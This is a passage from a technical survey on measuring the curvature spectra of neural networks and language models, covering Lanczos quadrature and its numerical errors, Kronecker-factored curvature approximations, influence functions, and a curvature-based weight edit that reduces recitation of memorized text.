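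The method has two sources of error. The error from the random probes shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of their number, as Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2022) explain in *Randomized matrix-free quadrature for spectrum and spectral sum approximation*. Using more probes does not reduce the second error, which comes from stopping the Lanczos iteration after m steps.

For large models, the number of Lanczos steps is the main limitation. With one probe, the estimated weight of a group of k eigenvalues has a typical relative error of about √(2/k), which is 1.4 percent for 10,000 eigenvalues. The estimated weight of a single eigenvalue is much less reliable and falls below a tenth of its average value in about a quarter of cases. The estimated location of an isolated eigenvalue is more reliable than its weight, because Lanczos can find the eigenvalue even if the probe has only a small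 component along its eigenvector.

Gauss-Radau quadrature bounds the second error. To find how many eigenvalues exceed a chosen value λ, we add one row and column to T and choose the new diagonal entry so that λ becomes an eigenvalue of the enlarged matrix. The total weight above λ is then a lower bound, and adding the weight at λ gives an upper bound. This requires no further products with H.

For λ = 2 in the example, the new entry is 2.07, and the enlarged matrix has eigenvalues 4.08, 2 and 0.22 with weights 0.30, 0.16 and 0.54. Multiplying the weights by 3 puts the number of eigenvalues above 2 between 0.90 and 1.39, and the true number is 1. Repeating the calculation for many values of λ gives an error band around the whole spectrum. The band does not account for the randomness of the probe or errors in the products.

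### Ghost eigenvalues

Because the recurrence subtracts only two earlier vectors, it depends on exact arithmetic to keep the new vector perpendicular to all the others. In the example, three vectors span the whole space, so the remainder after the third step should be zero. In float32 it will typically be around 10⁻⁷. Rescaling this rounding error to length 1 produces a fourth vector, and after six steps T has second copies of the eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0, called ghost eigenvalues, with almost no weight.

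In a large matrix, ghosts (duplicate copies of eigenvalues already found) appear long before the number of Lanczos vectors reaches the matrix's dimension. Once Lanczos has found an eigenvector accurately, later vectors should have no component along it. Rounding reintroduces a tiny component, and each multiplication by H enlarges it, as in power iteration. If the eigenvalue is at least four times as large in absolute value as any other, the component grows by a factor of about 8 per step. It becomes large again after about 8 steps in float32 and about 18 in 64-bit arithmetic, so higher precision delays ghosts but doesn't prevent them.

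In a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, Granziol found that 25 steps produced a spectrum with the same overall shape as one computed with perpendicular vectors, but with several ghosts. He therefore advises using fewer than 20 steps and often uses 10. In another test, he attributed to a ghost a Ritz value with a weight of about 10⁻²⁷, far below the roughly 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ expected for a single eigenvalue of that model.

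The usual remedy is reorthogonalization, which removes from each new vector its components along all earlier ones. This takes little computing time. When Granziol and Juarev ran eight steps with reorthogonalization on a model of similar size, everything apart from the Hessian-vector products added only 1.8 percent to the computing time. But reorthogonalization needs a lot of memory, because the computer has to keep every earlier vector.

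### A few eigenvalues or the whole distribution

Lanczos finds eigenvalues at the ends of the spectrum first, so a few steps can be enough for the largest ones. *Hessian Surgery* (2026), which adjusts a trained image classifier along its leading Hessian eigenvectors, needed only 10 steps to recover nine large eigenvalues. The largest was about 62,000 times the size of the bulk. Lanczos finishes after as many steps as the matrix has distinct eigenvalues. On that scale the bulk is practically a single point, so the matrix behaves as if it had ten, the nine large ones and the bulk.

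The choice of data caused a larger error there. The space spanned by the nine eigenvectors computed from 128 images was on average 24 degrees away from the one computed from 512 images. With 256 images, the angle was 14 degrees.

For each large Ritz value, the last β times the absolute value of the last entry of the corresponding eigenvector of T gives an error bound. In exact arithmetic, H has an eigenvalue within that distance of the Ritz value. For 3.87 in the example, the bound is 0.80 × 0.79 = 0.63, and the true eigenvalue, 4, is 0.13 away.

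Estimating the whole distribution takes many more steps because most eigenvalues of a trained network are tiny compared with the largest. Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m², where λ₁ is the largest. By this rule, 10 steps resolve eigenvalues about 100 times smaller than the largest, and 1,200 steps resolve those about 1.4 million times smaller.

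If the eigenvalues fill the range from 0 to λ₁, the Ritz values after m steps roughly follow the zeros of a Chebyshev polynomial. These zeros crowd together at both ends of the range, so the smallest is at about 0.6λ₁/m².

An indefinite matrix, which has eigenvalues of both signs, is harder because zero lies inside the range of eigenvalues instead of at the end. Meterez and colleagues estimate that the Hessian's negative eigenvalues make a given number of steps only as effective as half that number would otherwise be. Ten steps would then reach a factor of 25, and 1,200 steps would reach a factor of 360,000.

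Even that estimate can be optimistic. If the eigenvalues filled the range from −λ₁ to λ₁ evenly, the Ritz values near zero would be about 3λ₁/m apart, so 1,200 steps would resolve eigenvalues only down to about λ₁/400. Lanczos does better on actual Hessians when the large eigenvalues are few and isolated, because it can converge to them first and then resolve the narrower range that remains.

Formal guarantees are little help for small eigenvalues. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru, 2021) bounds the average distance the estimated eigenvalues would have to move to match the true ones. Its theorem requires 1,201 steps to guarantee that this distance is below 1 percent of the full width of the spectrum, and a single probe is enough for a model with 168 million weights. For 10 steps, it guarantees only that the distance is below 126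 percent of the width, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 100 percent. Even the 1 percent limit doesn't ensure that small eigenvalues are accurate, because if nearly all eigenvalues are close to zero, an estimate that sets every eigenvalue to zero also meets it.

### 1,200 steps on a small language model

Meterez and colleagues made the most detailed measurement so far. They used the transformer from their test of the quadratic approximation. The model has 150 million weights (168 million with the embedding matrices) and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They trained it on 3 billion tokens with batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024, and measured the spectra 10, 50 and 100 percent of the way through training.

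At each of these points, they ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on the Hessian and on the Gauss-Newton matrix, each with and without the rescaling used by Adam, the optimizer that trained the model. Adam divides the update of each weight by a running average of the size of its gradient, so the rescaled matrix describes the curvature that affects Adam's steps. They averaged each matrix-vector product over 10 million tokens.

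Without reorthogonalization, the calculation quickly lost accuracy around step 100 at any precision. Meterez and colleagues therefore stored all 1,200 vectors and orthogonalized each new one twice against all the previous ones. The vectors took up about 750 gigabytes across 16 H100 GPUs. This matches the model's size, since 1,200 vectors of 168 million four-byte numbers take 806 billion bytes, or 751 binary gigabytes.

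On four artificial matrices with known spectra, two of them simple power laws and two copied from the model's estimated spectra, the method's estimates stayed close to the true values even for very small eigenvalues. One random probe was enough. Repeating a measurement with 100 million tokens instead of 10 million did not significantly change the result. These checks are strong, but the artificial tests cover the Lanczos calculation and the quadrature, not rounding error in a real model's matrix-vector products.

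The spectra often split into a head and a tail. At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the head contained about as many eigenvalues as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Its eigenvectors were mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the final residual stream into token scores. At a batch size of 1,024, this pattern disappeared. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam, which rescales each weight separately. They suggest that the eigenvectors of the unembedding layer's Hessian line up with individual weights, so Adam can cancel this curvature completely when the batch is large. With small batches, Adam divides only by the square root of the curvature, so the head remains visible.

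In the tail, the i-th eigenvalue was roughly proportional to i^(−0.96) for the Gauss-Newton matrix and i^(−0.65) for the Hessian. The exponents hardly depended on the batch size or on Adam's rescaling. The tail eigenvectors were spread over all layer types, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each.

The exponent is less certain for the Hessian than for the Gauss-Newton matrix, because the Hessian's negative eigenvalues widened the error bands. Meterez and colleagues studied only one model size, one architecture and one optimizer. It is unknown whether larger models have the same tail.

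Once Adam's rescaling was included, the Hessian's negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors were almost entirely in the input layers of each MLP, which read from the residual stream. The MLP is the part of a transformer block that processes each position separately.

Meterez and colleagues suspect that these eigenvalues come from neurons that are almost never active. The weights of such a neuron receive almost no gradient, so Adam's running average of their squared gradients falls toward zero. Dividing by the square root of that average then magnifies even slight curvature. If they are right, these eigenvalues reflect the optimizer's state more than the shape of the loss.

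Starting Lanczos from the gradient instead of a random vector shows how the gradient is distributed over the eigenvectors. In a quadratic model, training can still lower the loss along eigenvector uᵢ by (∇L·uᵢ)²/(2λᵢ). With Adam's rescaling, this possible reduction fell off slowly in the part of the tail that the runs could resolve, as a power of i with an exponent between −0.1 and −0.2 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and between −0.3 and −0.6 for the Hessian. Theoretical work usually assumes an exponent below −1, which would concentrate the remaining loss in the leading directions.

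If the exponent of −0.15 held from the first direction onward, the first 10,000 of 10 million directions would account for only 0.3 percent of the loss still to be removed. The largest eigenvalues determine how big a step can be before training becomes unstable, but they would then be of little use for finding where the loss can be reduced further.

### Ten steps on very large models

Granziol applied Lanczos to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. He used 10 steps in most runs and four in one especially slow run. He promises hundreds of leading eigenvalues in his introduction, but 10 steps can give at most 10 Ritz values.

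On the text collection Wikitext, the ten eigenvalue estimates from the Lanczos run ranged from −82,222 to 21,408. One of them, 0.0145, had practically all the weight, so it represents almost all of the 70 billion eigenvalues. The other nine had a combined weight of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, equivalent to about 50 eigenvalues.

The Ritz values on either side of 0.0145 were −7,015 and 4,249, which are 12 and 19 times smaller in absolute value than the largest. The run didn't separate anything closer to zero. This resolution is worse than both the factor of 100 from the simple rule and the factor of 25 for an indefinite matrix. A power-law tail like the small model's could be present without being visible.

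A second run, on news articles, gave two Ritz values that look doubtful. One, at −71,472, was close to the most negative value (−72,160) and had about a ten-thousandth of the weight expected for a single eigenvalue. The other, near −29,400, had less than a millionth of that expected weight. By the standard Granziol applied to the 1.5-billion-weight model, both could be ghosts or rounding errors.

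Granziol and Juarev then ran Lanczos on a 120-billion-weight model from OpenAI, again for 10 steps. They used Wikitext sequences of only 64 tokens, kept only the vectors that the recurrence needs, and did no reorthogonalization. They saw no obvious signs of rounding problems and take this as an indication that the calculation was correct. This is weak evidence, because they did not have a more accurate spectrum to compare with, and the finite-difference step may have been too small to change many of the weights.

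Both large models had large negative eigenvalues. Granziol finds this strange in a trained model, since the loss must curve steeply downward in some directions. He and Juarev suggest the models have not memorized the text, and that this might help explain why language models make up facts. They call the plot only indicative.

Granziol's results for Pythia-12B, a model trained on the public Pile dataset, give the suggestion some support. With 20 steps, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when he used more text from the Pile. On Wikipedia articles, they shrank but remained large. He describes the articles as data the model was not trained on, but the Pile contains a copy of English Wikipedia, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate familiar text from new text.

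The amount of text is another possible cause, because random variation between texts spreads the eigenvalues outward in both directions. For small models, the test with 100 million tokens is direct evidence that the spectrum is stable, and so is Granziol and Juarev's finding that 30 times as much text made no meaningful difference for Pythia-160M. Granziol and Juarev didn't have the computing resources to repeat this test for the 120-billion-weight model.

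Even if an eigenvalue of −82,000 is accurate, the loss may not fall very far along its eigenvector. In the quadratic approximation, a step of length 0.007 in that direction lowers the loss by about 2, which is roughly the whole loss per token of a good language model. The approximation must therefore fail at a shorter distance. Evaluating the loss at a few points along the estimated eigenvector would show where it fails. Computing that eigenvector requires either storing all ten Lanczos vectors or repeating the run.

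### Counting eigenvalues near zero

The number of eigenvalues that are effectively zero suggests how many directions in weight space don't affect the loss, but rounding and the choice of threshold make this number hard to determine.

In Granziol's two runs, nearly all the weight was on 0.0145 for Wikitext and on about 10⁻⁶ for the news articles. He asks whether 10⁻⁶ counts as zero and notes that it is about ten times the relative precision of float32. However, rounding errors in the eigenvalues of T scale with its largest eigenvalue, and are around 0.01 when that eigenvalue is 82,000. If the eigenvalues of T were computed in float32, neither value can be distinguished from zero.

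Granziol suggests that a different random probe on Wikitext would probably have given a value closer to 10⁻⁶. But judging by the Ritz values and weights he reports, changing the probe would typically shift the average eigenvalue by only about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so rounding is a more likely explanation for 0.0145.

*Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) ignores eigenvalues in a band around zero whose width is proportional to the estimated largest eigenvalue. It does this because Lanczos resolves the cluster near zero only to limited precision, and because multiplying the loss by a constant shouldn't change which eigenvalues count as negative.

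The second reason matters for a result in *WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of quantization-aware training, in which a model learns to work with weights rounded to a few bits. *WinQ* found similar numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues in a LLaMA model with a billion weights, and concluded that training slows down because it gets stuck near saddle points, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others.

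Li and colleagues counted an eigenvalue as zero if it was between −0.001 and 0.001. After 80,000 training steps, 41 percent of eigenvalues counted as zero with 3-bit weights, 55 percent with 2-bit weights and 63 percent with 1-bit weights. The largest eigenvalue was about 6 with 3-bit weights, about 2 with 2-bit weights and less than 1 with 1-bit weights. The fixed threshold was therefore about a six-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue with 3-bit weights and more than a thousandth with 1-bit weights. Shrinking every eigenvalue by the same factor would also have raised the share counted as zero, without changing the shape of the spectrum.

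A fixed threshold is reasonable for their purpose, because at a given learning rate the absolute size of an eigenvalue determines how quickly training progresses along its direction. They also used the finding to make training up to four times faster. They periodically moved the weights partway toward their rounded values, which increased the largest eigenvalues, and added random noise to the weights. This speedup is better evidence that the method is useful than that the exact percentages are correct. By the rule for indefinite matrices, separating eigenvalues at a six-thousandth of the largest takes about 155 steps.

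### Depth against model size

With reorthogonalization, memory use is proportional to the number of steps times the number of weights. The last column of this table gives how many steps' Lanczos vectors would fit in the 0.81 terabytes that Meterez and colleagues used.

| Weights | One vector | Vectors for 1,200 steps | Steps that fit in 0.81 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 million | 0.67 GB | 0.81 TB | 1,200 |
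| 1.5 billion | 6 GB | 7.2 TB | 134 |
| 70 billion | 280 GB | 336 TB | 2 |
| 120 billion | 480 GB | 576 TB | 1 |

Storing 576 terabytes would fill 7,200 H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Disks could hold the vectors more cheaply, but every step would have to read all the earlier ones. Time is a problem as well. Granziol's products for the 70-billion-weight model took about three hours each on eight GPUs, so 1,200 of them would take 150 days. (A later section compares the computing cost of deep runs with that of training.)

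Granziol and Juarev describe a form of reorthogonalization that uses only the most recent vectors, which saves memory but may not prevent ghosts. A ghost grows along an eigenvector that Lanczos found earlier, and the recent vectors alone usually don't contain that direction.

Another option is to skip reorthogonalization and accept the ghost eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that Lanczos quadrature works well without it, and that earlier authors were too quick to call the method unstable. *Stability of the Lanczos Method for Matrix Function Approximation* (2017) proves a related result about applying a function of a matrix to a vector. Rounding multiplies the usual error bound by at most a factor proportional to the number of steps, and adds a small error that shrinks exponentially with the number of bits.

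These results don't necessarily conflict with the loss of accuracy that Meterez and colleagues saw near step 100. A ghost shares the weight of the eigenvalue it duplicates, so the total weight in that part of the spectrum stays about right. But each ghost also uses up a step that could have found a new eigenvalue. The lost steps hardly affect a smooth summary of the spectrum, but they matter when looking for eigenvalues a million times smaller than the largest.

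Running many more Lanczos steps without reorthogonalization might save memory, though it would take more computing time. Only three vectors would need to be kept, which take 1.4 terabytes at 120 billion weights. Running several thousand such steps on the 168-million-weight model and comparing the result with the existing spectrum would show whether this works.

Storing the vectors as 16-bit numbers would halve the memory, but the two studies that tried it disagree on whether it reduces accuracy. On Pythia-160M, with full reorthogonalization, Granziol and Juarev found almost no difference between storing the vectors in bfloat16 and float32, apart from slightly broader outliers at one finite-difference step. They conclude that bfloat16 is sufficient for large language models. Meterez and colleagues, using a model of nearly the same size, found that storing the vectors in float16 reduced accuracy.

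Float16 keeps more digits than bfloat16 but covers a narrower range of sizes. It starts to lose digits below 6 × 10⁻⁵, and a typical entry of a Lanczos vector with 168 million entries is about 8 × 10⁻⁵. For a vector spread evenly over the weights, float16 is still more precise, with an overall rounding error of about 0.03 percent, compared with 0.15 percent for bfloat16. However, some software replaces very small float16 numbers with zero, which would erase more than half of the entries. Multiplying each vector by a large constant before storing it would prevent this.

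The number of steps and the purpose of the measurement are a more likely explanation. Meterez and colleagues say the earlier large-model work used around 10 to 20 steps, and Granziol and Juarev judged their spectra mainly by the isolated large eigenvalues. An error too small to notice in those eigenvalues could still distort a tail that spans six orders of magnitude. So bfloat16 is probably adequate for finding a few large eigenvalues, but nobody has shown that it is adequate for a run with many steps. For the largest models, the choice of precision makes little practical difference, since storing 1,200 vectors for 120 billion weights would take 288 terabytes even in bfloat16.

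## Kronecker factorizations of curvature

Lanczos iteration runs out of memory on large models because each of its vectors has as many entries as the model has weights. Kronecker factorization avoids these long vectors by replacing the curvature matrix with a simpler one whose eigenvalues and eigenvectors can all be computed. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the standard version, K-FAC, to speed up training.

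### Two small matrices for one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, computed with a label drawn from the model's own predictions, as the Fisher matrix requires. The gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is then gᵢaⱼ. The Fisher matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for a language model, averages products of two such gradients. Its entry for the weights connecting j to i and l to k is

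mean of gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ.

K-FAC replaces this with

(mean of gᵢgₖ) × (mean of aⱼaₗ).

The two expressions are equal if the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its output, though it is enough for the products gᵢgₖ and aⱼaₗ to be uncorrelated.

The averages form two small matrices, A = mean of aaᵀ and S = mean of ggᵀ. Their Kronecker product, A ⊗ S, replaces each entry of A with that entry times the whole of S. The layer's exact block is the mean of aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ, which K-FAC approximates by A ⊗ S.

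A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights. Its exact block has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries and would fill 18 petabytes. A has 17 million entries and S has 268 million, for a total of 285 million, or 1.1 gigabytes. Together they are 16 million times smaller than the exact block, but they still have about four times as many entries as the layer has weights.

The eigenvalues of A ⊗ S are the products of the eigenvalues of A and S. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, then the weight matrix uvᵀ is an eigenvector of A ⊗ S with eigenvalue λμ. If A has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and S has 2 and 0.5, the product has 6, 2, 1.5 and 0.5. For the large layer, 4,096 eigenvalues of A and 16,384 of S give all 67 million eigenvalues of the approximate block. Each eigenvector can be stored as u and v, which takes 20,480 numbers instead of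 67 million. It represents a component of the layer that reads the input along v and writes to the output along u.

Multiplying by the approximate block is also easy. The block maps a weight change V to SVA, and its inverse maps V to S⁻¹VA⁻¹ if both factors are invertible. Optimizers use the approximation mainly for this inverse, as do influence functions, which estimate how removing a training example would change a prediction.

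Language models add a complication because they apply the same layer at every token position. The weight gradient for a text is a sum over positions, so the exact block contains terms that pair different positions. Zheng and Proutiere describe two simplifications. K-FAC-expand drops these terms, and K-FAC-reduce pools the positions. If a weight always has a gradient of 1 at one position and −1 at another, the gradients cancel and the exact curvature is 0, but K-FAC-expand adds their squares and gets 2.

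In layers after the last attention operation, the dropped terms average to zero, because each position's gradient depends only on its own sampled label and the labels are independent. In earlier layers, the loss at one token contributes to the gradients at many positions, so the terms generally don't average to zero.

### When inputs and gradients are related

K-FAC can misestimate curvature even in a layer with one input and one output. Suppose the input and gradient are (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability. The weight's gradient is their product, which is always 0, so the true curvature is 0. But the mean squared input and mean squared gradient are both 2, so K-FAC gives 4. If the pairs are instead (2, 2) and (0, 0), the true curvature is 8 and K-FAC still gives 4. Both cases have the same factors, so the factors alone don't determine the true curvature.

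More data doesn't help either, because K-FAC's estimate converges to A ⊗ S rather than to the layer's block. With a million samples, both averages would be close to 2 and the estimate would be close to 4. Randomized SVD and Lanczos iteration, by contrast, use products with the actual matrix, so they get closer to its spectrum with more probes or steps.

K-FAC is exact for some simple networks. According to *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), it equals the Hessian in linear networks with squared loss. In deep linear networks it matches the Gauss-Newton block of every layer, but not the curvature between layers. This is because a linear network's backward pass multiplies by the same matrices for every example, so the average of ggᵀ over sampled labels doesn't depend on the input.

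Activation functions break this independence. When its weighted input is negative, a ReLU neuron outputs zero and passes no gradient back, so the input determines whether there is a gradient at all. Cross-entropy loss also breaks it, because its second derivatives depend on the predicted probabilities, which depend on the input.

### What the eigenvalue correction repairs

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, proposed keeping K-FAC's eigenvectors but measuring the curvature along each one. For the eigenvector uvᵀ, the corrected eigenvalue is

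mean of (u·g)²(v·a)².

K-FAC uses the mean of (u·g)² times the mean of (v·a)² as the eigenvalue. The corrected method, EK-FAC, needs a second pass over the data because it can measure the eigenvalues only once the eigenvectors are known. It also stores one eigenvalue per weight, which adds 67 million numbers for the large layer.

With one input and one output, there is only one direction, so EK-FAC gives the exact answers, 0 and 8. In larger layers, it gives the smallest sum of squared errors over all entries that is possible with K-FAC's eigenvectors. The corrected eigenvalues also have the same sum as those of the exact block.

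EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues but can't correct its eigenvectors. Suppose the input is (2, 1) or (2, −1) with equal probability, and the gradient at the output always equals the input. Then A and S are both diagonal with entries 4 and 1. K-FAC's eigenvectors point along the four individual weights, with eigenvalues 16, 4, 4 and 1. The measured curvatures along those weights are the same, so EK-FAC's correction changes nothing.

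The exact eigenvalues are 17, 8, 0 and 0. The weight from input 1 to output 2 always has the same gradient as the weight from input 2 to output 1, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no curvature. Both K-FAC and EK-FAC estimate the curvature of that change as 4. Neither can represent the relation between the two weights, because no single uvᵀ can change two weights together the way the true eigenvectors do.

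### Curvature between layers

K-FAC and EK-FAC normally treat each layer separately, which sets all curvature between layers to zero. Granziol and Juarev used their Hessian-vector products to test this assumption on two language models. They multiplied the Hessian by a random unit vector v. For each transformer layer, they then set the entries of v outside that layer to zero, multiplied again, and compared the parts of the two products that belong to the layer. If there were no curvature between layers, the two parts would be identical, giving a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1.

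| Model | Layers | Mean relative error | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B, on Wikipedia text | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek coder, 1.3B, fine-tuned on code | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 |

Granziol and Juarev conclude that block-diagonal approximations can fail catastrophically. The two results don't support this equally well.

The layer's part of the second product, x, comes from the layer's own weights. The layer's part of the first product is x + y, where y comes from all the other weights, so the relative error is the length of y divided by the length of x + y. For a random probe, the expected squared length of each contribution is proportional to the sum of the squared Hessian entries that produce it. The squared relative error therefore estimates what fraction of the sum of squared entries in the layer's rows comes from outside the layer's own block.

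For Qwen, the share is 0.94², or about 89 percent. The remaining 11 percent is about three times what a block would contain if the squared entries were spread evenly over the matrix. The measured cosine similarity of 0.31 is consistent with this. In a large matrix without dominant directions, x and y should be nearly perpendicular, so the expected cosine is the square root of 0.11, or about 0.34.

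For the coding model they don't. If x and y are perpendicular, the relative error can't exceed 1. A larger error requires y to cancel part of x. This can happen by chance, but reversing the signs of all the probe's entries outside the layer would make y reinforce x instead, and both sets of signs are equally likely. An average error of 1.21 over 24 layers, with a standard deviation of only 0.15, means most layers had an error above 1.

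A few dominant eigenvectors could make such cancellations large. For example, with a single dominant eigenvector, x and x + y would point in the same or opposite directions, so each layer's cosine would be near 1 or −1. The cosines could still average close to zero, but their standard deviation would then be near 1. The reported standard deviation is 0.13, and much of that may come from the last layer, which Granziol and Juarev describe as the only notable exception to the near-zero similarity.

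Numerical noise explains the numbers better. If noise makes up nearly all of the product with the masked probe and about half of the squared length of the product with the full probe, the expected relative error is about 1.2 and the expected cosine is 0. That much noise is plausible. Granziol and Juarev expect an error of order 10⁻² for products in bfloat16, which would be about 0.002 per layer if spread evenly, and the layer's part of the full product had a length of only about 0.004. Granziol and Juarev mention mixed-precision arithmetic as an option in this experiment but don't say which precision they used for the products.

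The same noise would hardly affect the Qwen result, where the corresponding length was about 0.09. Repeating the coding experiment in float32 with two different step sizes would show whether its result reflects curvature or noise, because real curvature should give nearly the same product at both step sizes.

Even the Qwen result doesn't directly give K-FAC's error, because the test used the full Hessian, while K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix. In networks with ReLU-like activations, these two matrices differ only in the blocks between layers, as Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Hessians Matter*. Some of the 89 percent may therefore be curvature that the Gauss-Newton matrix doesn't include. On the other hand, each block in the test covered a whole transformer layer with several weight matrices. K-FAC gives each weight matrix its own block, so it also drops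 the curvature between weight matrices in the same layer, which counted as inside a block in the test.

Random probes also reveal little about the leading eigenvectors. A Hessian could have one eigenvalue of 10, whose eigenvector lies entirely within one layer, and 10,000 eigenvalues of 1, whose eigenvectors are spread over many layers. The leading eigenvalue would contribute 100 to the sum of squared entries, and the others together would contribute 10,000. The test would show most of the curvature lying between layers, although a block-diagonal approximation could represent the leading eigenvector perfectly. Real models may behave similarly. In the 150-million-weight model of Meterez and colleagues, the largest eigenvalues belonged mostly to the unembedding layer at small batch sizes, while the tail was spread over all types of layer.

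### Comparing K-FAC with better curvature

Hong and colleagues separated the errors that K-FAC combines. They trained networks on 1,617 small images of handwritten digits and kept the networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They then moved from the Hessian to K-FAC in four steps and measured the error after each. The error was how far a training gradient ended up from its original value after they multiplied it by the inverse of the approximate matrix and then by the exact Hessian.

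They also tested how well influence functions based on each matrix predicted the effect of removing random halves of the training data, which required retraining about 5,000 networks for each setting. The table gives each step's share of the total increase in error and of the total loss in prediction quality, for networks with eight layers of width 16.

| Step | Error after 10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs | Quality loss after 10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs |
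|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4 / 3 / 0% | 72 / 19 / 5% |
| Dropping curvature between layers | 7 / 13 / 8% | 13 / 26 / 47% |
| Using Kronecker eigenvectors (EK-FAC) | 30 / 27 / 51% | −2 / 30 / 9% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues | 60 / 58 / 41% | 18 / 24 / 39% |

Across the eight combinations of training time, depth and width that Hong and colleagues report, K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues account for more than half of the error in five, but never for more than half of the loss in influence quality. These results only partly support the claim in their abstract that the eigenvalues cause most of both. After 1,000 epochs, the curvature between layers matters most for influence quality, although dropping it causes only 8 percent of the error.

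The overlap between the Kronecker eigenvectors and the leading eigenvectors of the exact blocks also fell with network depth, and the share of curvature between layers rose. Both trends are worrying for large models, but the networks were fully connected with at most eight layers, and Hong and colleagues warn that even the ranking of the methods may not carry over to transformers.

The eigenvalue correction helped less in the language-model experiments of *Under the Influence*, which used GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The paper describes K-FAC and EK-FAC as the most faithful approximations in theory among those it tested, but the correction did not clearly improve the search for relevant training examples, so the main experiments used plain K-FAC.

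This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on digits. The language-model experiments compressed the gradients before applying K-FAC and rescaled them so that only their directions counted. They also judged the scores by whether the highest-scoring examples had a chosen grammatical or factual property, not by whether the scores predicted the outcome of retraining.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reduce EK-FAC's otherwise fixed error with more computation. Influence functions need the solution x of Gx = b, where b is a gradient and G is the Gauss-Newton matrix plus a small multiple of the identity. EK-FAC solves this with an approximate matrix P in place of G. The paper's method, ASTRA, then computes the residual b − Gx using products with the actual Gauss-Newton matrix, and adds a multiple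 of P⁻¹(b − Gx) to x.

For a single weight, let G = 3, P = 4 and b = 1. The first answer is b/P = 0.25. Adding the full correction once gives 0.3125, adding it again gives about 0.328, and further rounds approach the true value, b/G = 1/3. With these corrections, the error in P affects only the speed of convergence.

ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 rounds, and it improved influence estimates in almost all settings tested. The gain was largest for a convolutional image classifier, where EK-FAC makes additional assumptions. Averaged over several trained models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual retraining outcomes rose from 0.25 to 0.6. This is strong evidence that EK-FAC's errors can matter in practice.

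All of these studies apply the inverse of the curvature matrix, which gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out low-curvature directions made the predictions of influence functions worse. A method could therefore do badly on these tests and still find the leading eigenvectors accurately, or the reverse. The overlap measurements on digit classifiers test the leading eigenvectors directly, but there seems to be no comparable measurement for a large language model.

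Checking a single K-FAC eigenvector w would take only one Gauss-Newton product, Gw, where G now has no added multiple of the identity. If w has length 1, its dot product with Gw is the true Gauss-Newton curvature along w, which we can compare with K-FAC's value, λμ. If Gw is a multiple of w, w is a true eigenvector. Restricting Gw to the layer's own parameters separates the error within the block from the curvature between layers. K-FAC's leading eigenvectors could also replace the random starting vectors in a block Krylov method, whose later products would correct them.

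### Memorized text in the flat directions

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) uses K-FAC eigenvectors to separate the parts of a network used to recite memorized text from those used more generally. Earlier work found that the loss is sharply curved around individual memorized examples. But Merullo and colleagues argue that when curvature is averaged over many texts, the directions used for memorization look flat, because each memorized example depends on its own directions. They argue that directions shared by many texts keep a high average curvature.

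Averaging the curvature can dilute the sharp directions of individual examples. They write that these directions largely cancel, but strictly that can't happen, because Gauss-Newton curvature is never negative. A direction with curvature 100 in one text out of 10,000 and 0 in the rest has an average curvature of 0.01, while one with curvature 1 in every text has an average of 1.

They used about 20 million tokens to compute A and S for the MLP layers of OLMo-2-7B, a language model with public training data. They compared activations from memorized and ordinary text at the input of the MLP in layer 22. The half of the input directions with the lowest curvature responded 23 percent more strongly to memorized text, while the 10 percent with the highest curvature responded 26 percent more strongly to ordinary text.

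To test whether the flat directions matter for recitation, they removed those directions from the weights. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of the components uvᵀ and ranked the components by λμ. They kept the top components that together accounted for 60 percent of the total curvature and deleted the rest. In the language model, they did this for two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25.

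The table compares the edit with two alternatives by the share of memorized passages that the 7-billion-weight model still completed exactly. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove. The other method deletes the smallest singular values of the weight matrices without using curvature information.

| Edit | Training text | Historical quotes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
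| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD of the weights | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

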